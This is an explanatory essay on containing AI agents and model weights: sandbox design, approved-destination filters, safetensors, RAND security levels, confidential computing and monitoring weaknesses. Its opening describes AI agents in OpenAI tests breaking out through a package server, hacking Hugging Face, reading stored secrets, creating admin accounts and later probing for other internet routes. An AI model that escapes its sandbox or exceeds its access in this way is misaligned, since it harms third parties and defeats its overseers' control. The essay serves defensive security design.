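Once online, agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using accidentally published login details and flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. InfoQ (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Agents also took over a customer's program at the cloud company Modal. The program accepted requests from anyone, but the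 agents did not get past Modal's own isolation.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July and blamed AI agents, but did not know which model they used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, 11 days after agents regained internet access. The agents that triggered it were attacking OpenAI's own systems in a separate test run. They read 956 stored secrets and used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over a machine that ran Artifactory. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and connected the two attacks. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its role in the Hugging Face break-in, although Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's server in its records.

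### Why the package server was part of the boundary

A component belongs to the trusted computing base if an attacker who controls it could break the security guarantee. OpenAI wanted to guarantee that code in the sandbox could not reach the internet. The sandbox could send requests to Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet. An attacker who controlled Artifactory could therefore reach the internet from the sandbox, so the guarantee depended on Artifactory's code even though the server was outside the sandbox.

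A smaller sandbox would not have closed this route. The agents needed Artifactory to install packages, so even a flawless sandbox would have passed their requests to it. seL4 would also have passed on requests from any agent with a capability for the package server.

Artifactory was also a large target because it manages accounts, runs plugins and handles many kinds of package. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that credit OpenAI with finding eight numbered vulnerabilities in it. The flaws that OpenAI describes were in at least four parts of the server: the code that fetches files from elsewhere, the login system, the store of container images and the code for Ruby packages. The login flaw was in an old feature that JFrog had kept, similar to the obsolete code that BoringSSL's developers deleted. A company whose agents never use Ruby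 could also do without the code for Ruby packages.

The flaw in the image store threatened a second guarantee, that OpenAI's test containers run only software the company has chosen. An agent used the flaw to replace a trusted container image with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement.

JFrog argues in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that repair speed is now the leading factor in security. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, almost six weeks before OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Fast patching protects JFrog's other customers, but it can't prevent the first use of a zero-day.

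JFrog also estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, or about 340 years on a single GPU. It is unclear how much of that time went into the attack and how much into ordinary test work, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing time an outside attacker would use.

OpenAI could have closed the route by simplifying the package server's connections. Suppose staff copy packages in advance to a server with no internet connection. An agent that takes over this server still can't reach the internet, however many flaws the server has, as long as the system for copying packages in can't also carry data out. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, similarly traces the escalation to one shared piece of infrastructure with more access than it needed.

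### Approved destinations at Vercel and Docker

An approved route also failed in Vercel Sandbox, the service that researchers attacked in the $1 million challenge. A filter on the host compares each outgoing connection with the customer's list of approved destinations. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that AIR, a security start-up, had found a way around the filter.

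The flaw involves how servers handle digital certificates, which they use to check each other's identity. An agent could make an approved server forward data to a server that was not on the list. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so the filter had no forbidden connection to block. AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel needed time to find a fix. AIR had found no evidence that attackers had used it.

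Brandon Tuttle had described the general danger two months earlier in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026), written for Vercel. He argued that the practical security boundary includes every destination an operator permits. One of his examples was a trusted package service that attackers turn into a relay.

An attacker could use either AIR's flaw or PwnEscape, the kernel flaw from the challenge, without the other. When Vercel launched the challenge, it acknowledged that isolation requires both the microVM and the network controls to hold. They cover different exits, so neither makes up for a failure of the other.

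Each approved destination also adds a server that the sandbox's owner usually can't inspect. Suppose each one has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that lets an agent pass data through it. With three destinations, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. With 20, it is about 18%. Shortening the list of destinations reduces this risk without changing the sandbox's code. According to Vercel's documentation, though, its sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, so customers have to make the list themselves.

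Approvals can also become outdated. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool for running coding agents. The tool recorded which destinations a developer had approved for an add-on but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update could therefore send the developer's access keys to an attacker. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. Docker released a fix on 30 November.

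### What OpenAI removed and added

Most of OpenAI's emergency measures were removals. From 20 July, staff blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off research sandboxes from Artifactory and all other outbound network access. They later removed Artifactory from that environment. They also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The longer-term plan includes more additions. The last column below is inferred from how the agents got out in July.

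| Change | Type | Likely effect on the July route |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Artifactory from research sandboxes | removal | closes it |
| Limit outbound access to a few approved destinations | removal | closes many alternatives |
| Run every research sandbox in a microVM | addition | little, because agents could reach Artifactory from inside |
| Add a second layer of network isolation around the whole cluster | addition | blocks it if the rules also cover supporting services |
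| Put more sensors and tripwires on hosts | addition | earlier detection |
| Monitor the models' written reasoning | addition | an alert more than a day before the break-in, by OpenAI's estimate |

The removals are incomplete. High-risk workloads can still use a cached internet service when a task needs it. In May, agents misused WebCache to set up a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI now applies several layers of control to such connections, but the cache is still part of the trusted computing base.

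In May and June, staff saw some of the warning signs and let the work continue, so more sensors would not have been enough. OpenAI has therefore changed how staff respond to alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change may matter as much as the new software, because staff no longer have to prove that the danger is real before pausing.

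### Fewer parts or more layers

Additions like these seem to conflict with keeping a containment stack small. The best argument for simplicity is that every protection adds software with its own flaws and privileges. Artifactory and WebCache were both meant partly to limit the agents' contact with the internet, and agents used both to get out. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Extra parts also need connections and settings, and OpenAI acknowledges that several unrelated changes can together open a gap. Engineers have a realistic chance of checking every route out if there are few parts.

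Defenders of layered security can reply that nobody knows which flaws remain. OpenBSD and curl still had flaws after decades of careful work. OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that had full control of its virtual machine, until it turned to Artifactory. A design that relied on the virtual machine alone would have given that agent internet access immediately. OpenAI argues that attackers who face several independent controls have to defeat all of them at once.

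Both arguments can be right, depending on how good the existing protection is. Suppose a company adds a second layer that fails 20% of the time. If the layers are independent, an attacker gets through only when both fail. But suppose the new layer also has a 3% chance of a flaw that opens a separate way out. The overall risk is then

1 − (1 − chance that both layers fail) × (1 − 0.03)

| First layer fails | Risk with one layer | Risk with a harmless second layer | Risk if the second layer may open a new route |
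|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 6.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 3.4% |

With these invented numbers, the second layer is clearly worth adding to a weak protection despite the new risk, but it makes a system with a strong protection less safe. A good additional layer is therefore small, has few privileges and does little with data from the agent.

A simple barrier also has to block a route that only one other component protects. OpenAI had containers, virtual machines and network controls, but on the route through Artifactory the only effective barrier was Artifactory's own code. A firewall rule that let Artifactory contact only public package registries would have been a second, very simple barrier. It would probably have blocked the first site that agents reached on 8 July, a public page for tracking software bugs. It would not have been perfect, because agents can also pass data through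 a registry. They stored files and stolen login details in an account on one public package-storage service.

Defence in depth therefore conflicts with simplicity only when a layer has to do complicated work. Examples are a web cache that fetches pages for an agent and a monitor that interprets everything the agent does.

### Work that needs packages and the web

Removing every permitted service would avoid the problem but make many tasks impossible. Tuttle points out that an agent may need to copy a code repository, install a library, call an AI model, query a database or upload its results. OpenAI's spreadsheet and protein database tasks depended on files the agents could not reach.

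Removing access can also make agents more likely to attack their environment. OpenAI found that its models probed their environment most often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes a later case in which an internal OpenAI model looked for other ways to reach the internet after the server that relayed its sandbox's permitted traffic failed. A company that cuts off access therefore also needs to withdraw the tasks that depend on it, or at least let agents report without penalty that a task is impossible.

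Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package registry only while trusted code installs the libraries. The operator then removes that access before any code from the agent runs. Vercel's customers can do this without restarting the sandbox. This approach works well for repairing a program with a known list of libraries, but not for an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another one.

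For less predictable work, a company could copy a large part of a public registry to a server with no internet connection. Agents could then install most packages at any time, but between updates some copies would have vulnerabilities already fixed in the public versions.

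## Storing model weights: simple file formats, few copies and narrow links

Model weights are easier to isolate than a coding agent, because a stored file doesn't need access to a package registry or the web. A developer can save the weights in a simple file format, keep few copies and limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. But to run the model, a company has to load the weights into graphics processors (GPUs), and the software for that is large and changes constantly.

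### From pickle to safetensors

A model's weights are grids of numbers called tensors. A weight file needs only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But for years, users of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can store almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions. Opening a pickle file from a stranger can therefore run the stranger's code.

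HiddenLayer, a security company, described pickle as one of the most vulnerable formats and the most common on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model on the site built to give an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded it, although security researchers may have built it.

Hugging Face's engineers designed safetensors to hold only data. A file starts with a number that gives the length of its header. The header lists each tensor's name, shape, type of number and position in the file, and the tensors' numbers follow. If the header lists a tensor with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns of 4-byte numbers, that tensor should take up 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 = 4,194,304 bytes, so the program loading the file can check that the start and end positions are that far apart. The program then copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

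The AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI ordered an outside audit of safetensors before making it their default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants from Trail of Bits each spent a week on the library, which is mainly in Rust and has no unsafe blocks in its core. They made ten findings, none of high severity.

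The most notable flaw was that the library didn't check whether the file ended where the last tensor did. Someone could add data to the end, and two programs might then read the same file as two different models. Hugging Face's engineers changed the library to reject such files. The header was also ambiguous because it uses JSON, a common text format that programs interpret in slightly different ways. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended eventually replacing JSON with a simpler format designed for the purpose.

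Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. The unresolved one was that the library accepts tensors with no numbers in them. The engineers tried to forbid these but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. One of the nine fixes was only partial. The tool for converting old PyTorch files to safetensors had to open them first, which could run any code inside. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, but the danger remained for anyone who confirmed.

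HiddenLayer later showed that Hugging Face's online conversion service had a similar weakness. An attacker could use a malicious file to take over the service, which had permission to propose changes to other people's models. The new format worked as intended, but attackers could still exploit the conversion from the old one.

PyTorch's developers have also made pickle safer by restricting what a file can do when a user loads only weights. In April 2025 they disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code despite this restriction, and they had already fixed it in a newer version. Safetensors files contain no instructions, so reading them doesn't require the filtering of unsafe instructions that a restricted pickle reader still needs.

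Safetensors has since become standard in the field. In April 2026 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). But the format protects only the person who opens a file. It can't show whether someone has tampered with the weights to make the model misbehave, and it doesn't stop a thief from copying them.

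### RAND's five security levels

The best-known plan for preventing theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protections for weights |
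|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep weights inside the company and log access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Keep weights on servers only, and encrypt them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few central stores and interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Separate the storage physically and limit its output in hardware |
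| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND recommends limiting copies because one badly protected copy undoes the protection of all the others. Even the SL2 rule was not universal in May 2025. In the talk *Security* that month, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, which works on the highest security level, said researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

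Selling access to a model makes it harder to keep only a few copies of its weights. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its most capable models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic now sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights have to be in data centres that several companies run. Each site can be well protected, but someone has to check all of them.

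At SL3, even authorised researchers can't read the weights directly. RAND suggests three other ways to work with them. Researchers can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns the model's reply. They can run any code on a server that can send out very little data. Or they can use a computer with no outside connections in a locked room, where they can do whatever they want but can't take anything digital in or out.

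These interfaces reduce the attack surface in different ways. The reviewed functions limit what people can request, so their safety depends on the code that implements them. The other two put few limits on the researcher's code and rely on limiting the data that can leave. RAND also recommends that any program that reads the weights be simple and include as little outside code as possible.

These restrictions would make researchers' work less convenient. RAND notes that many existing ways of working, including the use of popular software for debugging and studying how models work internally, give full access to the weights and would break the rules. At SL4, the remaining attack surface has to be small enough for people to check all of it, which reduces productivity much more.

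RAND combines these reductions with more layers of protection: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. Several of these layers, such as a locked door or a cable that can't carry much data, could be simple enough to add little risk.

The experts agreed on most of the measures for SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 was already enough against anyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024.

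### Attempts to reach the highest level

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. The SL5 Task Force has gone further by drafting a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

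Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and the systems that must read them. Each enclave would occupy a single site and contain only the software it requires. Every program would need testing and a digital signature before it could run. AI agents doing research would run their experiments outside the enclaves.

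The rules would make it very difficult to train one model across several sites, which companies increasingly want to do. The sites' computers have to exchange large amounts of data, but the draft would not allow a direct network connection between two enclaves. Anything too large for the narrow exit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with one such delivery a day, but they call this speculative and list the problem among their main open questions.

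A narrow exit can also make the enclave itself more complicated. One of the draft's suggestions for saving bandwidth is to put any system that handles a lot of data inside the enclave, but this puts more software next to the weights. Processing results inside and sending out only a summary has the same effect on a smaller scale.

Companies seem to fall well short of this standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates the security of leading AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. Outsiders can't easily check such estimates, because companies don't publish most details of their security.

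### Why a limit on outgoing data is simple

Anthropic has published some details of the more than 100 security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to the weights, and employees' computers can run only approved programs. Two-person approval is a simple rule that could greatly reduce risk. If each of two employees independently had a 1% chance of being bribed or hacked, the chance for both would be 0.01%. RAND warns that the software enforcing the rule must not have an override, since one person could then act alone.

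Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The reasoning is that weights are very large, while most of what a model produces is small. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, sending that much data takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days. The table compares this with ordinary connections and with the limits that RAND gives as examples, assuming a model of one terabyte.

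| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 5% of the weights per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |
| 1% of the weights per year (RAND's example for SL3) | 100 years |

RAND's SL4 figure works out to about 12.7 kilobits per second, almost 80 times slower than the one-megabit link. It applies to all outgoing network connections combined, while the SL3 figure covers only servers where researchers can run their own code.

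The limit is simple because the device enforcing it only has to count bits, without identifying weights, suspicious requests or senders. A filter that inspects outgoing data for stolen files, by contrast, has to interpret data that an attacker may have chosen. RAND suggests enforcing the SL4 limit in hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity. Then even an intruder who controlled every server in the enclave could not move the weights out quickly over the network. For that one guarantee, the trusted computing base shrinks to the limiting hardware, provided no other connection exists.

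Anthropic's first version was less simple, because it relied partly on security systems that detect unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic said its initial measures would almost certainly not be perfect. It hopes to lower the limits until it would probably detect a theft before it was complete. To set the limits, its engineers also had to work out what data was leaving their systems and why, which helped them detect and respond to attacks.

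A slow link is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. OpenAI's alert in July came 11 days after its agents had regained internet access. In that time, a one-megabit-per-second link could carry about 119 gigabytes, or 12% of a one-terabyte model. A link at RAND's SL4 limit could carry about 0.15% of the model.

Whether such a limit is practical depends on how a company uses the model. One of RAND's examples for researchers allows 400 kilobytes an hour, which is roughly 65,000 words of plain text and more than anyone could read in that time. That would be far too little for a public service. If a million people use a model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, the replies alone come to 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte takes only 83 minutes. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful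 and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The two sides may have disagreed because they had different uses in mind.

The limit also doesn't prevent someone from carrying away a storage device, so guards and locked rooms are still necessary. An intruder, or a model that has taken control of its own servers, could still run the model or alter the weights without sending them anywhere. The limit doesn't protect small secrets either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable training method may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal one.

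A list of approved destinations controls where data can go, and a bandwidth limit controls how much can be sent. If the list fails because of a flaw in an approved server, as Vercel's did, the bandwidth limit still applies. Lists of approved destinations are among the security goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, according to CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition. CoSAI describes several of these controls as planned rather than finished.

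### The software that runs a model

A company can store weights with very little software, but running a model takes a lot. The server reads the weights from storage, decrypts them and copies them into the memory of its GPUs. A driver in the host's kernel controls the GPUs, and serving software above it groups users' requests and divides the work. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so several have to exchange data over very fast connections, often between servers. The narrow link therefore has to be at the boundary of the whole cluster, and all the software inside could access the weights.

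GPU drivers are among the largest parts of an operating system. In 2020 the news site Phoronix found that the driver for AMD's graphics processors made up about a tenth of the Linux kernel's source code, although most of that code was automatically generated definitions. Developers can't easily drop the driver or write a small replacement, because it has to match complicated hardware that changes with each generation.

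Researchers have found serious flaws in several other parts of this software. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described one in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use Nvidia GPUs. A malicious container could exploit it to take full control of its host. The following month, Wiz reported flaws in Nvidia's Triton, a program for serving models, that could let an attacker without credentials take over the server and steal its models. Nvidia has fixed all of these flaws. The toolkit flaw is especially relevant to AI sandboxes, because code in a container normally needs such a tool to use a GPU.

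In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several serving programs, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, had also used pickle for messages between their own processes. An attacker who could reach those channels could run code on the server. Oligo found that developers had copied the faulty code from one project to another. A company that had replaced every pickle file on its disks with safetensors could still have been using pickle on the servers that held the weights.

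Confidential computing uses protected-memory hardware to reduce how much of this software must be trusted. The processor encrypts part of its memory and blocks other programs, even the host's kernel, from reading it. It can also produce a signed statement of which software is running in the protected part. A company can then release the key to its weights only to servers verified to be running approved code. This removes the host kernel from the trusted computing base for secrecy, but adds the processor's own security features and the small programs built into it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

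The hardware is not yet good enough to stop the attackers that RAND had in mind. RAND's 2024 report noted that GPU versions of the technology had no protection against physical attacks. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found two gaps in Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. Blackwell relies on protected memory in the server's main processor, and Nvidia still doesn't promise that Blackwell will resist an attacker with physical access. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. But chip makers need years to add such features, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask now.

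In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected memory of recent Intel and AMD processors. With access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered secret keys that let them forge the signed statement. They could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, because it relied on the main processor. Intel and AMD both say that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. A company that controls its own building can partly make up for this with guards, but one that rents servers has to trust the owner's guards.

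### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has stripped down the servers that run its models further than most companies have. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for iPhones and other devices to process themselves. Its main aim is to keep users' data private, even from Apple's staff, rather than to protect model weights, but both aims require a server that does very little besides run a model.

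The servers use Apple's own processors and a reduced operating system based on parts of iOS and macOS. Apple's engineers wrote new software for running the models, mostly in Swift, another memory-safe language. They left out many of the tools normally used to run a data centre, including the remote shell, which is the usual way for an administrator to log in and type commands. An attacker who stole an administrator's password therefore could not use it to log in this way.

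| What Apple left out or restricted | What it gained | What its operators gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | No administrator access for an attacker to steal | They can't log in to a faulty server to investigate |
| Debugging tools | No built-in way to look at a running program's data | They have to reproduce faults elsewhere |
| General-purpose logs | Users' requests don't end up in log files | They see only a fixed set of measurements |
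| Loading new code while running | An intruder can't simply install a program | Every change needs a new release |
| Keeping users' data after a request | Little for a later intruder to find | They can't examine past requests |

These restrictions apply even during a serious failure, when engineers would most want to override them. Apple publishes the software the servers run, and a user's device checks that a server is running a published version before sending it a request, so Apple can't secretly add a login tool later. Outside researchers can examine the software, and Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

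Private Cloud Compute still isn't small in the way seL4 is. It includes a full kernel and a GPU driver, and Apple has not proved either correct. Apple mostly removed ways for people to access and inspect the system. That is a sensible priority for a server that does one job, because most of the removed tools served staff rather than users.

Other AI companies would find parts of Apple's design hard to copy. Apple designs the processor, the operating system and the serving software, so it can change all of them together. Most of its competitors buy GPUs and depend on the manufacturer's driver. The design also suits a finished model much better than one under development. Researchers need to train models, examine their internal workings and try new code every day, which would be impractical on a server that accepts only published releases.

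It also makes a model harder to monitor. Apple wants its staff to see as little as possible of what users ask and how the model replies. A company that runs powerful agents may want to record everything they do, which requires software that reads their output.

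## Monitoring software: the watcher as a target

A company that wants to check what its agents do needs several programs to record the agents' actions and raise an alarm. These programs can fail or come under attack like any others, and faults in monitoring tools have caused some of the most serious computer incidents of recent years. Parts of a monitor can be very small, but the part that judges whether an agent is doing harm is increasingly a language model, which nobody can review line by line.

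### The five parts of a monitor

Suppose a coding agent tries to open a file of passwords. A collector, usually on the host, records the command and its result. The transport sends the record to a store on another machine. An analyser checks whether the record looks suspicious. If it does, an alarm alerts a person or pauses the agent.

| Part | What it relies on | What an attacker who controls it can do |
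|---|---|---|
| Collector | The host's kernel, for a true account of the agent's actions | Leave out or invent records, and often take over the host |
| Transport | Proof that records come from the real collector | Drop or change records on the way |
| Store | Everyone who can write to it or manage it | Destroy evidence and read whatever the records contain |
| Analyser | Complete records, and safe handling of hostile text | Make harmful actions look harmless |
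| Alarm | The analyser's verdict, and somebody to respond | Keep anyone from finding out |

A monitor is unusually exposed because it must process data that the monitored party wrote. An ordinary server can reject strange input, but a monitor must record it, since strange input is often the first sign of an attack. Many monitors also have extensive privileges. A collector may run inside the kernel to observe every program, and a gateway that records calls to AI models usually holds their access keys.

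### A flaw in a logging library

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write logs. Volunteers maintain it, and thousands of programs include it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US account, traces the flaw to July 2013. A user requested a feature that let Log4j look up data on other servers through a Java interface called JNDI, and supplied the code. The volunteers reviewed the code and added it.

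Log4j performed these lookups even when the request appeared in the text of a log message. Programs constantly log text that strangers send them, so a stranger could send a program text that made it fetch and run the stranger's code.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021, more than eight years after the volunteers had added the feature. Analysts at the US standards agency NIST rated its severity 10 out of 10. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was recording 400 attempts a second to exploit it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 18 years of one person's full-time work. The board found less successful exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it didn't have complete data. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 were still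 of vulnerable versions.

Less code would have prevented this flaw. SLF4J's *Comments on the log4shell(CVE-2021-44228) vulnerability* points out that the older Log4j 1 and a competing library, Logback, did not have the flaw because they never performed lookups in log messages. Logback's developers wrote the page, but anyone can check the claim in the source code.

The repairs to Log4j support the same conclusion. Its developers first restricted the feature, but researchers soon found another flaw that let attackers run code. The developers fixed that flaw in the next version by removing lookups in messages completely and switching JNDI off by default. Two more flaws followed in December, so removing the feature did not make the rest of the library safe.

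During the emergency, many operators deleted the file that contained the faulty code. A user named Brugman reported that, with the new version of Log4j, this also disabled lookups in the settings. Programs could then write their logs to unexpected places, where log-gathering tools might not find them. Apache Log4j's *Release notes* (2024) describe a tidier solution in a test version of Log4j 3, which moves JNDI support into a separate module.

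### A faulty update to a security sensor

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a sensor that checks computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its Windows sensors a file of new detection settings. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the settings were meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

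The file contained no program code. An interpreter in the sensor reads such files and compares their patterns with activity on the computer, as SC Media UK explains. The new type of pattern had 21 fields, but another part of the sensor supplied only 20 values, according to a summary by the training company Sologic. Trying to read the missing value, the interpreter read memory outside the list of values, and Windows crashed.

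Many of the computers then restarted and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

No attacker was involved, and modestly reducing the sensor's code would probably not have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists among the remedies an added check that keeps the interpreter from reading past the end of its input. A memory-safe language might not have prevented the crash either, because a program that stops at a bad read inside the kernel can crash the whole computer.

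Moving the interpreter out of the kernel would have been more effective, because the same mistake would then have stopped the sensor but left Windows running. A slower release would also have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed.

### A compromised model gateway

LiteLLM is a free gateway between a company's software and the AI models it uses. It gives developers one way to call many providers' models, and companies can use it to record those calls. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it.

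The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, says the attackers stole an access token in late February by exploiting a misconfiguration. Trivy's team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of the scanner.

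LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically on every build, without specifying which release to use. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the scanner ran in the same environment as the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers apparently took these credentials and used them on 24 March to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched any computer that installed it for cloud access keys, database passwords and other secrets.

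LiteLLM's developers say this lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is much more plausible. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would make only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that larger number, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations simply take the newest version.

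The number of victims is unknown, since download counts may include many downloads by one company's systems. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was one of thousands of affected companies. Mercor (2026) later reported that the attack had exposed sensitive information about a very small share of its nearly five million experts. The attack could have lasted longer, but researchers noticed it because a mistake in the malicious code crashed one of their machines, according to the security company Integrity360.

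The attackers uploaded altered packages directly to the registry without touching the project's source code, so a smaller LiteLLM would not have prevented this attack. Fewer connections between the parts of the build system would have prevented it, since scanning does not require publishing credentials. LiteLLM's developers have since begun to run tests, scans and releases in separate environments.

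Users could protect themselves by pinning a specific version. LiteLLM's official container image did this, and its users were unaffected. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. That would have been long enough here, but waiting also delays fixes. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a flaw in LiteLLM's own code for checking access keys. The flaw could give a stranger access to the gateway's database and the credentials it manages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May, so users needed that fix quickly. To avoid delaying such fixes, PyPI recommends separate arrangements for security updates.

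A company that uses only one provider could call it directly instead of through a gateway, but the company would then have to record the calls some other way.

### Parts that can stay small

An append-only log is a store that accepts new records but offers no way to change or delete old ones. A short code, called a hash, can make tampering visible. The store calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

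new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

Here H is a standard hash function, whose output changes completely if any of its input changes. If an intruder alters the tenth record, its hash and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the store could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another machine. If the store offers no delete function, stolen login details like those that OpenAI's agents read in July would be much less useful for hiding evidence. The log can't show whether a record was true when it was written, and someone still has to free up space when the disk fills.

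A one-way link carries records out of the sandbox's network but lets nothing back in. Engineers can build one from an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Blocking inbound traffic this way depends on very little software. The main drawback is that the receiver has no way to request a lost record again. To compensate, the sender can number the records and send each one twice. If the link loses one record in a thousand at random, it will lose both copies of a given record about once in a million.

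A one-way link doesn't protect the analyser from hostile text. But the attack on Log4j required the logger to contact an outside server, which a logger with only a one-way link could not have done. In 2021, some operators created a similar barrier by filtering outgoing traffic from affected systems.

A stop switch can be simpler still, because it doesn't have to read anything the agent wrote. It might be a relay that cuts the host's power or network connection. A company can set it to stop the agents if the monitor's regular signal fails to arrive. An attacker then gains nothing by crashing the monitor, but every fault in the monitor interrupts the company's work. If the monitor runs 99.9% of the time, the agents are down for almost nine hours a year. A faulty update to the monitor, like CrowdStrike's, would stop all the agents at once.

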